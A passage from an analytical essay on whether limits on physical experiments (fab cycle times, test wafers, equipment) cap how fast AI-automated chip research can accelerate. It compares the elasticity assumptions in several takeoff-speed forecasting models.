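| σ | Rise in L and H at which acceleration stops | F at that point | Fastest growth rate, relative to today (λ = 1) |
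|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 65-fold | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1,300-fold | 16 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 million-fold | 512 | 20 |

The last column is lower than F because ideas get harder to find as H rises. A 65-fold rise in H cuts the growth rate from the same effort by a factor of 2.3, so a fivefold research input makes chips improve only 2.2 times as fast as today. In the bottom row, chips would reach their physical limits before the acceleration ended, assuming those limits allow about a million-fold improvement. So for σ of 0.9 or more, a shortage of experiments would hardly affect whether chip progress keeps accelerating.

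With growth again starting at 35% a year and λ at 1, the loop takes about seven years to improve chips 65-fold if σ is 0.7, compared with twelve years at a steady 35%. If σ is 1, H reaches infinity in the formula after the same seven years.

Infinite growth is an artefact, and Ord shows that even approaching it requires a strong assumption. An AI developer has to go round the feedback loop repeatedly, using each improved system to make the next, and each round takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however much the system improves in each round. In the chip loop, each round includes making the new chips in a fab, so the loop would fall behind the σ = 1 forecast even if thinking substituted well for experiments. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since Ord finds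 kinds of growth that keep speeding up without reaching infinity in a finite time.

#### Growth spurts

The acceleration in the table is temporary for every σ below one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. They study AI software and reach a more general version of the same condition, in which progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above one. These are the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. In the chip loop, s measures the response of research effort.

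The spurt ends for the same reason that the fab tasks came to dominate in the ten-task example. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, training an AI model requires two processes whose computing costs add up. AI makes only one of them cheaper, so the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total cost.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out what happens in the very long run if the supply of experiments never grows. When σ is above one, growth is explosive if r is above 1. When σ is exactly one, it is explosive if (1−α) × r is above 1. When σ is below one, it can be explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion without AI. Bloom and colleagues found a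 β of 0.2 for semiconductors, which rules out this case for chips, at least on past trends. But growth may accelerate for a long time before the limit takes hold. With σ at 0.8, the chip loop would keep accelerating until chips were 1,300 times better, which is about twenty years of progress at the historical pace.

Companies can also check this condition by measuring s, which is roughly the share of research spending that goes to thinking, by engineers or AI, if a lab spends its budget well. An r of 5 implies that acceleration ends when this share drops below 20%. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure how research responds to AI directly, without assuming a formula for how the inputs combine. For AI software, they calculate that each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. Their rough estimate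 is 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been increasing lately. A chip company could do a similar calculation by comparing how fast its projects move before and after each new generation of AI tools.

#### Smaller returns, smarter AI and a head start

The figure of 65 depends on several assumptions besides σ. Lower returns to research (r) end the acceleration much earlier. If r is 3, it stops when chips are 13 times better, and with *GATE*'s r of about 1.8, it stops when they are roughly 60% better. With α at 0.4, the acceleration never begins if r is below 1.67.

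Better chips may also raise L by making each AI copy more productive, as well as by running more copies. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that doubling hardware lets developers run twice as many copies and also train models that are roughly twice as productive per unit of computation. L would then grow with the square of H. Progress accelerates until s falls to 0.1, when L has grown about 430-fold and F is 6.6. Because L grows so much faster, chips need to improve only 21-fold to reach that point. The stronger feedback raises the peak growth rate from 2.2 to 3.6 times today's, but the spurt ends at a lower level of technology.

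AI might also give chip research a large head start. So far L has grown only because chips got better, but companies could put many more AI systems on the task as soon as they automate it. If L jumps tenfold on the first day and then grows in step with chips, acceleration ends after a 6.5-fold improvement. If it jumps a thousandfold, s falls to 7% immediately and s × r is 0.36, so the loop never accelerates. Progress starts at about seven times today's pace (with λ at 1) and then slows, which an outside observer might see as a sudden burst that fades over the following years. With σ at 0.7, the larger the initial jump in L, the less the feedback loop can accelerate progress afterwards.

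### The argument as four premises

The case that experiments will hold back automated chip research has four premises, and each of them affects the height of the ceiling.

1. *The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below one.* If it is one or more, unlimited thinking raises research input without limit.
2. *Experiments are a sizeable share of chip research.* With σ at 0.7, the ceiling is 8.5 if experiments account for 40% of research cost, but 215 if they account for only 10%.
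3. *More thinking does not make each experiment much more informative.* If better planning and measurement let a lab learn five times as much from every lot, E is in effect 5 instead of 1, and the ceiling rises from 8.5 to 42.
4. *The supply of experiments grows slowly.* The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of lots, so a lab that runs ten times as many can reach ten times as much.

If all four premises hold, unlimited AI thinking can raise the research input to chips only by a limited factor, but that factor could be in the tens of millions, because the first premise allows a σ of 0.95. The stronger conclusion, that experiments will soon hold back chip research, requires a σ clearly below one, perhaps 0.8 or less. Most of the disagreement among forecasters is over values between 0.7 and 1, the range where this conclusion changes.

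The premises about elasticity and informativeness also overlap. When a lab hires more engineers, part of the benefit is that they plan better experiments, and any measurement of σ taken from real labs already includes this. Adding a separate gain in information per lot would count the same improvement twice. The gain counts separately only if it goes beyond what the measured labs could do, for example because AI builds a kind of simulator that no lab had at the time of the measurement.

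In AI software research, the feedback loop weakens the premise that experiments stay scarce. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same computers. Better algorithms therefore increase both cognitive labour and experiments. Better chips give a semiconductor company more cognitive labour and cheaper simulation, but they don't give its fab any more test wafers. To get more wafers, the company has to buy machines and build cleanrooms. Otherwise, it has to find a way to learn the same things without them.

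## What counts as an experiment in chip research

The imaginary lab counts its experiments in lots per month, but real lots differ a great deal. One process engineer may need wafers to spend four months going through the whole fab, while another needs only a few machines for a few days. A circuit designer may need a single batch of finished chips near the end of a project, and an equipment maker may have to build a new machine before testing anything.

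### A learning cycle in process development

Suppose the transistors in a new manufacturing process leak too much current, and an engineer suspects one etching step. The engineer wants to test three settings of the etching machine (gas pressure, power and time), each at its present value and at one new value, which makes eight combinations. With 25 wafers in a lot, each combination gets three and one is left as a spare.

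All 25 wafers receive the same treatment at every step except this etch, so any consistent difference between the finished transistors comes from the settings. Engineers call this a *split lot*. They give each combination three wafers because identically treated wafers still differ a little by chance.

Testing every combination of ten settings with two values each would take 1,024 wafers, or 41 lots, even with only one wafer per combination. Engineers therefore have to guess which settings matter, and better guesses save wafers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that guessing is unusually hard in chip research because the process has so many steps, many of them depend on several variables at once, and nobody has a good overview of the whole process.

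The lot then needs a place in the fab. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) describes how this worked at D2, an Intel fab in California that developed new processes and made chips for sale on the same machines. The technology is long out of date, but the thesis follows an experiment in detail from the inside. D2 capped the number of experimental wafers in the fab, so an "integration" group chose which of the engineers' proposed experiments to run and how many wafers each would get. The group then wrote the lot's route, collected signatures from other departments and took the plan to a review committee.

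This took two days to a week, and paperwork waiting in queues caused much of the delay. If an engineer changed the experiment, the whole procedure started again. Making the chips then took about eight weeks.

When the wafers come out, technicians use tiny probes to measure the current in test circuits on them. They may also cut a wafer to view its transistors from the side in an electron microscope. One learning cycle ends and the next begins when the engineer compares the eight groups and decides whether to adopt a new setting, try more values or investigate a different step.

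If preparing the lot at D2 took a week and interpreting the results took another week (the interpretation time is a guess), a cycle lasted ten weeks. Instant thinking would have removed those two weeks, and the resulting eight-week cycle would have allowed 25% more cycles a year. That is half the gain in the earlier example of a 90-day cycle.

### How long wafers spend in the fab

The fab's part of the cycle has become longer since then. A fab's *cycle time* is the time a wafer takes from its first step to its last. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in 2021 that cycle time averages about 12 weeks, that advanced processes take 14 to 20 weeks, and that a finished wafer can require up to 1,400 steps, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers.

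The fab repeats similar steps for each layer of the chip, so engineers measure speed in days per mask layer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017), Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best fabs at 0.8. An EmbeddedRelated comparison of several other estimates put the figure at one to two days, probably nearer to two.

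Chips have also gained layers with each generation. Semiconductor Engineering gave these figures, which assume about one day per layer. (The names in nanometres are labels for generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

| Generation | Mask layers | Days in the fab |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 40–50 | about 40 |
| 14nm and 10nm | 60 | 60 |
| 7nm | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| 5nm, as projected in 2017 | up to 100 | up to 100 |

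The projection for 5nm was based on fabs continuing to use the older lithography machines. Fabs instead switched some layers to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print in one pass a pattern that the older machines print in several. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cycle time of TSMC's 5nm process at about three months, and that of its 3nm process at much longer.

Samsung, Intel and TSMC all began mass-producing 2nm chips, now the leading generation, between the middle and end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Chipmakers keep their cycle times secret, but they can be estimated roughly. BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs* found that each new generation has added 5% to 15% more mask layers. If cycle time grows in proportion, the three months at 5nm would have become 14 to 17 weeks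 at 2nm, two generations later. This estimate fits the Semiconductor Industry Association's range, but it may be too low, given what SemiAnalysis reported about 3nm.

Wafers spend most of this time waiting. Machines break down and lots arrive irregularly, so a machine that is busy nearly all the time usually has a queue in front of it. Wafers also wait for the rest of their lot. In Leachman's example, a wafer needs one minute in the lithography machine but can't leave until the other 24 are done, which may take 45 minutes in all.

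### Throughput and latency

The *throughput* of experiments is how many a fab completes in a month. Their *latency* is how long a single one takes.

A company can increase throughput fairly directly by buying more machines, since twice as many can process twice as many experimental lots. But the machines are expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that ten EUV machines, at $150 million each, could handle only about 15,000 wafers a month in TSMC's 3nm process. Each extra thousand wafers a month therefore requires about $100 million of EUV machines, before counting any other equipment.

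Spending more can only partly reduce latency. A company can shorten queues by leaving machines idle some of the time. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab running well below capacity can process wafers in little more than the time the machines need. A reader of that article wrote that good fabs usually aim for two to three times this minimum. If so, eliminating every queue would make experiments two to three times as fast, and any further speedup would require faster machines, smaller lots or fewer steps.

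A cheaper method is to let experiments jump the queue. D2 gave each lot a priority number. Staff kept a machine free for priority-1 lots, most experiments had priority 3, and wafers for sale came last, at priority 6. In 1998 a priority-3 lot could wait at most six hours before it moved to the front.

Rastogi simulated D2's seven newest lithography machines and found that changing the priority of experiments had a large effect on how long the experiments waited and a much smaller effect on production. Prioritising experiments probably works only while they are a small part of the traffic, since priority doesn't help if every lot has it. The software company FabTime warns that development wafers can lengthen the cycle times of production lots in the same fab.

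Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, makes the boldest promise about latency. According to Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm*, it offers to finish urgent 2nm lots in 15 days, about a seventh of the estimated 14 to 17 weeks. Rapidus plans to start mass production only in 2027, so it hasn't yet shown that it can do this for customers. If it succeeds, much of today's latency will turn out to come from fabs choosing to keep expensive machines busy.

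*Little's law* links throughput and latency. The number of lots in a fab equals the number started per month times the cycle time in months. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a fab that holds 12,000 lots and processes 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. If a fab caps the number of experimental wafers it holds at once, as D2 does, it can raise throughput by cutting latency. With a cap of 1,000 wafers that each take eight weeks, 125 finish every week, and halving the latency doubles that to 250.

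But extra throughput doesn't reduce latency, which limits how often engineers can learn from one result before planning the next experiment. Rastogi wrote that a new process could take about two years to develop. That is enough time for thirteen passes through the fab at eight weeks each, but only five to seven at 14 to 20 weeks. Engineers start new lots without waiting for the old ones to finish, but a lot that starts today can use only the results of lots that started about four months ago or earlier. Running ten times as many lots would still give the engineers only five to seven rounds of learning, a limit that the CES formula leaves out.

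### Short loops

Engineers can answer many questions without a finished chip. In a *short loop*, they put wafers through only the steps that matter for their question, then test them. To improve a chip's copper wiring, for example, they can skip the transistors and start with a blank wafer. They coat it with insulation, etch trenches in the insulation, fill the trenches with copper and count the wires that are broken or touching.

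A short loop with two mask layers would take two to four days at the usual one to two days per layer. The machine time for one full 80-layer lot would be enough for roughly 40 such loops. So a short loop improves both latency and throughput, often by more than a company could by buying more machines.

Engineers have relied on short loops for decades. *The use of short cycle test chips to accelerate yield learning* (McDaniel, Moursund and colleagues, 1991) reports how Hewlett-Packard used them while moving two manufacturing processes to a fab with larger wafers. Defects fell rapidly, and the engineers corrected many recurring faults before they affected full lots. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology*, a paper on a later generation of chips, describes short loops as common in developing chip wiring.

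Short loops can't show how steps far apart in the process affect one another. Heat from a late step can shift atoms that an early step put in place, and the damage shows up only on a wafer that has been through both. Engineers therefore use short loops to narrow the options and full lots to check that the whole process still works.

Short loops also make lots per month a poor measure of E. A lab could switch half its machine time from full lots to short loops and run twenty times as many experiments on the same equipment. Machine hours are a better unit, although they ignore latency. How much a lab learns per machine hour depends partly on how well its engineers choose between short loops and full lots, and that choice is cognitive labour. Simulation also replaces some wafers altogether.

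### Experiments on a new chip design

The physical part of research begins for circuit designers at *tape-out*, when they send the finished design to the manufacturer. A mask maker then produces a mask for every layer. Mask makers in a survey quoted by Semiconductor Engineering needed about seven days for a 28nm mask and almost thirteen for a 16nm or 20nm one. The wafers then spend 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced fab, and assembling and testing the chips can take another six weeks. Designers therefore wait roughly four to six months for *first silicon*, the first working copies of their chip.

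A fab can hold back some wafers before the wiring steps. If first silicon then has a fault in its wiring, the fab may be able to finish those wafers with corrected masks instead of starting again. Chipmakers also hold back wafers to make several products from one design. EmbeddedRelated quotes the chip company Pericom, which stored half-finished wafers and could turn them into various chips in as little as five weeks. A fault in the transistors would require another full pass through the fab.

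Designers use split lots too, but to test whether their chip can cope with normal manufacturing variation. According to an answer on the AnySilicon forum, which is for chip buyers and designers, these lots usually have 12 wafers, and the fab processes each pair differently so that some wafers have unusually fast transistors and others unusually slow ones.

A design project may need only a few lots like these, after a long period of work on computers, so AI can help a great deal before any wafer is processed. According to Inference Magazine, Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which decides where components go on a chip, cut the wiring length in one generation of Google's AI chips by 6.2%, but better layouts can increase computing power only by a limited amount.

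### Experiments on equipment and materials

Materials research includes some of the quickest experiments in the industry and some of the slowest. A chemist with a new light-sensitive coating can spread it on a wafer, expose it to a test pattern, wash it and look at the lines in a microscope. Because this takes only a few steps, a lab can screen many candidates. The best ones still have to go through full lots in a fab, because a coating that prints sharp lines may leave a residue that ruins a later layer.

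For equipment makers, the experiment may be the machine itself. An EUV machine costs more than $150 million, and BCG expected the next class to cost about twice as much. The maker has to design and build a prototype, get it working and test it on wafers. Chipmakers then have to install the final version in their fabs before it can improve any chips.

Davidson and colleagues also expect chip design to move much faster than ASML's research on lithography machines, with basic materials science sometimes taking longer still. They don't think the slowest part will set the pace of the whole feedback loop, because they think basic materials science contributes little to progress. They also expect AI to speed up the fast parts first and then find ways to shorten the slow ones.

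The history of fabs gives some reason to doubt that delays will shrink so easily. Lithography machines went from about 100 wafers an hour to 275, yet cycle times increased. In Semiconductor Engineering, Leachman attributes this to chips becoming more complicated faster than the machines became more productive. Companies used the better tools to make more advanced chips, and they might use AI the same way.

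### How α and σ differ between layers

Nobody has measured σ separately for design, process and equipment research, but these experiments suggest that it is probably highest for design, because computers predict most of what designers need to know. It is probably lower for process research, since many process questions can only be settled on wafers. It probably varies most within equipment and materials research, from close to the design value for optics that engineers can calculate to very low for the chemistry of a new coating.

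The experiment weight α is easier to estimate because it is a share of cost. *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from the American government's centre for science statistics (NCSES), breaks down 2022 research spending by type of cost. Labour here includes salaries, temporary staff and shares given to employees. The physical costs are equipment, materials, rent and depreciation.

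| Research in the United States | Labour | Physical costs | Other costs | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.16–0.36 |
| Semiconductor machinery | 57% | 21% | 22% | 0.21–0.43 |

The lower value of α counts only the physical costs as experiments. The higher one adds all the other costs, which could include anything from electricity to test wafers bought from another company's fab. With σ at 0.7, the ceiling is about 70 if α is 0.16 and about 11 if α is 0.36.

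Even the higher values may be too low, because some labour is physical. Technicians load wafers and run machines as part of the experiment, and an AI that only thinks can't replace them. Moris and Rhodes (2024), in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries*, report that technicians made up about 11% of research staff in the American semiconductor industry in 2021 and 43% in semiconductor machinery. If all of them worked on experiments and earned as much as the researchers, the upper limits would rise to 0.43 for semiconductors and 0.67 for machinery. Technicians probably earn less, which would make these figures too high, but the estimates still depend heavily on who counts as cognitive labour.

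The figures also cover only research in the United States, so they leave out TSMC's work in Taiwan and ASML's in the Netherlands. They combine design with process work, and about a fifth of the American semiconductor industry's research spending in 2021 went to software, which needs no wafers. The α for process research alone is therefore probably higher than the semiconductor row implies. Forecasters have used a value of 0.4, assuming that 60% of the inputs are cognitive. That value is at least plausible for the industry as a whole, though it isn't based on these accounts.

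A single α or σ for chip research is an average over different kinds of work, and it changes with the mix. Suppose that α is 0.2 in design and 0.6 in process research. The average is 0.4 if the two have equal budgets, 0.28 if design gets 80% of the money, and 0.52 if process research does.

Averaging σ is harder because the result depends on how progress in design and progress in process research combine. Suppose σ is 1 in design and 0.5 in process research, the two fields have equal budgets, and AI increases cognitive labour tenfold while the number of experiments stays the same. Research input then rises 6.3-fold in design and 1.6-fold in process research.

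Chip performance per dollar is roughly the number of transistors a dollar buys times the computation each transistor does. Better processes mainly raise the number of transistors and better designs mainly raise the computation per transistor, so the two growth rates add. If processes and designs each provide half of today's progress and λ is 1, chips improve 3.9 times as fast. From that speedup, anyone who treated chip research as a single activity with an α of 0.4 would conclude that σ was almost exactly 1.

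That can't last, because designers would eventually run out of ways to get more computation from the same transistors and would have to wait for better ones. In the extreme case, design and process research would limit each other as strongly as the ten tasks did, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. The same increase in thinking would then raise the overall research input only 2.5-fold, and σ would appear to be a little below 0.6.

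Inference Magazine points out that Nvidia couldn't move to smaller transistors between its Hopper and Blackwell generations of AI chips, and that quite a lot of Blackwell's extra performance came from making the chip bigger. Nvidia could still improve performance through design without a new process, but it can't keep making chips bigger for long. A forecaster who uses one σ for all of chip research might therefore need a value near 1 for the first years after automation and a lower one later.

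## How forecasting models treat experiments in chip research

Forecasters who model automated chip research have mostly used one equation for the whole industry, combining circuit design and fab work, but they treat experiments very differently. One model sets an explicit ceiling on what unlimited cognitive labour can achieve. Other forecasters scale down the returns to cognitive labour by a fixed share, set the elasticity of substitution (σ) to one, or count only companies' research spending. To compare these approaches, suppose that AI raises cognitive labour a thousandfold while labs keep the wafers, machines and fab time they have today.

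### The ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, introduced the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. By a cognitive task he means anything someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak and deciding how to fix it. The model's core is three CES functions, for goods and services, AI software research and hardware research. Each combines physical capital, human labour and the computing power that runs AI workers, according to the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

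In hardware research, machines and equipment perform a fixed fraction of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can do instead. Research input is therefore limited even with unlimited AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if unlimited AI automated every cognitive task but nobody added any capital, hardware research would go about 100 times as fast and GDP would rise about sixfold.

This guess implies a value for σ, given the experiment weight α. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* sets α at 0.3 for hardware research. The ceiling is (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ)), so

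100 = (1/0.3)^(σ/(1−σ))

Taking logarithms gives σ/(1−σ) = 3.82, so σ is about 0.79. The same calculation for GDP, where capital has a weight of 0.5, gives σ = 0.72. In a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, GDP rises only about fourfold, which would make σ 0.67.

The 0.79 depends on α and on the guessed ceiling of 100, both of which are uncertain. In Davidson's data, labour accounts for 65% of research costs, or as much as 90% if some unclear categories count as labour, and the data cover all kinds of research, not just hardware. With the ceiling still at 100, a labour share of 65% means an α of 0.35 and a σ of 0.81, while a share of 90% means an α of 0.1 and a σ of 0.67. If α is 0.3, σ is 0.74 with a ceiling of 30 and 0.83 with a ceiling of 300.

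Davidson also treats all human research work as cognitive. He suggests that forecasters who want to include physical labour, such as a technician loading wafers, should count it with the equipment. In the American accounts, including technicians raises the upper limit of α for semiconductors to 0.43. With σ at 0.79, that would lower the ceiling from 100 to about 25.

The guess is also about the speed of hardware progress, so it implies a σ of 0.79 only if the parallelisation exponent λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, it implies a σ of 0.88.

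If the guess is right, a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise research input to 29. That is still far below the lab's ceiling of 100, but equipment would account for 72% of research cost instead of 30%. Ceilings of 30 and 300 would give research inputs of 18 and 38 respectively, so uncertainty about the ceiling matters less here than it might seem.

### Equipment and the tasks AI cannot do yet

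The Full Takeoff Model also has a second bottleneck, with its own elasticity. Until AI can do every cognitive task, people have to do the rest, and their slower work limits overall output. Davidson's best guess for the exponent ρ between these tasks is −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of 0.67. For substitution between thinking and equipment, ρ is about −0.26. Using −0.5 for equipment, with α at 0.3, would give a ceiling of 11 instead of 100.

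People can also move between tasks. Suppose AI automates half of the cognitive tasks and the people who did them switch to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as many people, and if AI at least matches them on the automated tasks, cognitive output doubles. If the number of AI workers then grows without limit, output can rise at most another fourfold under the CES formula, or eightfold in total.

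In general, automating a fraction x of the tasks raises cognitive output by a factor of at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)³. One of the three factors of 1/(1−x) in the upper bound comes from moving people to the tasks that AI hasn't automated. There is no similar gain for equipment, because it keeps doing the same tasks after AI has taken over the thinking.

The next table combines the two bottlenecks. It shows how far unlimited AI could raise research input at each stage of automation if labs added no equipment.

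| Cognitive tasks automated | Largest rise in cognitive labour | Research input with σ = 0.79 for equipment | Research input with σ = 1 for equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 64 | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 29 | 126 |
| 100% | unlimited | 100 | unlimited |

How well cognitive labour substitutes for equipment hardly matters until AI does about three quarters of the cognitive work. Before then, the tasks still done by people limit research much more than the shortage of equipment does. The table also helps to explain why equipment is not among the seven parameters that Davidson lists as most important for takeoff speed. He measures takeoff from 20% to 100% automation, so most of it is over before the equipment ceiling matters. The penalty for working in parallel is third on his list.

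Chips improve very fast in the model despite the ceiling. In the median of Davidson's simulations, computation per dollar doubles every 3.1 years when full automation is ten years away, every 2.7 years when it is five years away, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away. The simulations also let research equipment grow by about 17% a year once investors recognise AI's potential, which raises the ceiling in proportion. They omit some of the delays in putting AI to work, and Davidson lists the need for physical experiments among the reasons hardware progress might be slower.

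### Billions of uploaded minds

Davidson chose a much higher ceiling for research than for GDP because of a thought experiment in which the smartest human minds are copied into computers and billions of these *uploads* run at 100 times human speed. It seemed to him that the uploads could speed up research a great deal. They could achieve much less if they had to provide people with goods and services using today's technology, because building a house, for example, would still take bricks and builders.

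This is a good reason for ranking the two ceilings but a weaker one for the figure of 100. It is weaker still for chips, because the intuition is about research in general. Much chip research happens in a factory, so process research probably falls somewhere between the two cases.

The *Takeoff speeds report* states that the model assumes 16 million people in hardware research, and that this is ten to a hundred times too many. The thought experiment's billion uploads, running at 100 times human speed, would do the work of 100 billion people, or 60,000 to 600,000 times as much thinking as today's actual researchers. How much this raises research input depends mainly on σ. With σ at 0.7, research input would rise to about 16 times today's level. With σ at 0.79, it would rise to between 63 and 77 times, close to the ceiling, and with σ at 1, to at least 2,300 times.

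An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, which an upload thinking 100 times as fast as a human would experience as 27 to 38 years. Suppose that developing a new process takes two years, as it did when Rastogi studied Intel's fab. Doing this 100 times as fast would take about one week, but Rapidus promises to finish an urgent lot in 15 days, so the uploads could not develop the next process that quickly. They could still make progress 100 times as fast on average if each round of experiments led to a much larger improvement than it does now, perhaps by skipping several generations of technology.

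They could spend decades of their own time on the results of one lot, plan the next one better, and use short loops for every question that didn't need a whole chip. Some would write better simulators. The thought experiment already includes these gains, so a forecaster who takes the ceiling of 100 from it and then multiplies by a further gain from better experiments counts them twice.

Inference Magazine considers the supply of experiments the most likely limit on automated research in chips, robotics and biomedicine. That is compatible with a large speedup. When research input is 29, experiments are by far the tighter constraint, but research still runs 29 times as fast as it does today. The two claims would conflict only if experiments held research to two or three times its present speed. Inference Magazine doesn't claim that they would, and neither the fab delays nor the uploads settle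 the question.

Another check is to ask the opposite question, how much faster today's researchers would go with unlimited equipment and free wafers. With α at 0.3 and σ at 0.79, the formula gives at most 3.9 times as fast. That may be too low, since engineers could test thousands of recipes without having to guess which ones were promising. If an engineer thinks ten times is more realistic and also accepts Davidson's figure of 100 for unlimited thinking, no σ fits both guesses with α at 0.3. Together, the two guesses imply an α of about 0.38 and a σ of 0.83. This α is close to the 0.4 that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill later used.

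The uploads' initial lead would shrink as ideas became harder to find. A sceptic in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes this point about AI software, arguing that researchers need more experiments to find each new idea, so progress slows once their experiments are as efficient as possible. For chips, with β at 0.2, a research input 100 times today's would make progress only 25 times as fast as today by the time chips had become a thousand times better.

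### A fixed discount for experiments

In their 2025 note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill account for experiments with a fixed factor and no ceiling. They multiply the returns to research (r) by 0.6, cognitive labour's share of the inputs. This lowers r from about 5 to 3, and later adjustments bring it to about 4.

That factor is right for the next 1% increase in thinking, but if σ is below one, it should fall as thinking becomes more plentiful. The table shows r after the correct discount but before the later adjustments.

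| σ | Today | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Progress accelerates by itself only while this figure is above 1. If the later adjustments apply equally at every level of cognitive labour, they raise each entry by about a third. The conclusion that r is probably "comfortably above 1" would then hold until cognitive labour had grown about 150-fold with σ at 0.7, or about 5,000-fold with σ at 0.8. With σ at 0.9, it would hold for any practically relevant amount of growth.

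The table's figures apply to the next 1% increase in thinking at each level. A forecaster who wants one discount for the whole increase, from today's level to a thousand times as much thinking, needs an average. With σ at 0.7, research input rises to 7.1, which is about 1,000 to the power 0.28, so the right discount is 0.28 instead of 0.6. It is 0.39 with σ at 0.8 and 0.51 with σ at 0.9. The authors' discount of 0.6 gives a research input of 63 for the same increase, about twice the result from the Full Takeoff Model.

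The *Takeoff speeds report* has a similar correction for AI software. Davidson notes that software improved over decades when the computing power for experiments grew exponentially, and that progress might have been slower with a fixed supply. He guesses that allowing for this would lower r for software from 3 to 2. This multiplies r by two thirds, close to the later 0.6 for hardware, and has the same weakness, because the right discount depends on how far cognitive labour outgrows experiments and a fixed fraction can't reflect that.

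### An elasticity of one and a low threshold for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) adds an economic loop to the feedback between research sectors, in which higher output pays for more investment. The slides for an earlier version (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begin with a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argues that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems of automating everything else.

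In the main version of the 2026 model, the tasks within each research sector combine with an elasticity of substitution of one. The paper acknowledges that this assumption leaves out bottlenecks. The assumption also helps explain why automating a small part of chip research has such a large effect in the simulation, where AI does all of software research and only 5% of the work elsewhere.

Suppose AI does all software research and a fraction f of the tasks in chip research. With an elasticity of substitution of one, a 1% rise in AI labour raises the research input to chips by f%. Chips eventually become r × f% better, where r is the returns to chip research. If r is 5 and f is 0.05, chips become 0.25% better. If r for software is 0.8, software becomes 0.8% better. Both improvements increase the amount of AI labour, so the original 1% rise produces a further 1.05% rise. Each round is slightly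 larger than the last, so growth accelerates.

Without the chips, the loop would produce only 0.8% and die away. The 5% is enough to change the outcome because chip research has such high returns. Davidson made the same point in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where a joint explosion in hardware and software can occur even if neither technology could set one off alone. A software r of 0.8 is the pessimistic end of the range there, and the best guess is 1.25. (The full 2026 model has more sectors and includes the economic loop, so its exact threshold will be different.)

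The result depends on the automated tasks' share staying at 5%. If σ were below one, that share would shrink, because AI would soon be doing its few tasks far better than people and machines could do the rest. Suppose σ between all the tasks is 0.67, Davidson's best guess for cognitive tasks in the Full Takeoff Model, and AI labour has risen a thousandfold. The share would then be only about 0.17%, and a further 1% of AI labour would improve chips by less than 0.01% instead of 0.25%. Adding the 0.8% from software gives about 0.81%, which is not enough to keep the loop going.

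The four authors' conclusion holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over more tasks fast enough. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives the same condition for the CES version of the earlier model. In this example, AI would have to do 62% of the tasks to keep the share at 5% after a thousandfold rise, and 98% after a millionfold rise.

For research that consists entirely of thinking, AI could keep up with that requirement all the way to full automation. Chip research is different, because perhaps 30% or 40% of its tasks require a fab. An AI that only thinks would therefore run out of tasks it could do after roughly a thousandfold rise in AI labour. In this example, a shortage of experiments would not stop the loop before that point, as long as automation kept pace. To go further, the AI would have to operate robots and machines, or replace some of the fab's tasks with simulation.

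With an elasticity of one, if AI does all the thinking in chip research and thinking is 60% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research input 63-fold, the same as under the fixed discount. If AI does only 5% of the tasks, the same increase raises research input by about 40%. The model's dramatic forecast comes from the feedback between technologies, not from a large speedup in chip research itself.

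### Spending in place of engineers and wafers

In *GATE*, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, hardware improves with research investment, measured in money. A million dollars counts the same whether a company spends it on engineers or on test lots, so the model has no σ for chip research. Users can change how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other, but that setting applies to the tasks that produce the economy's output.

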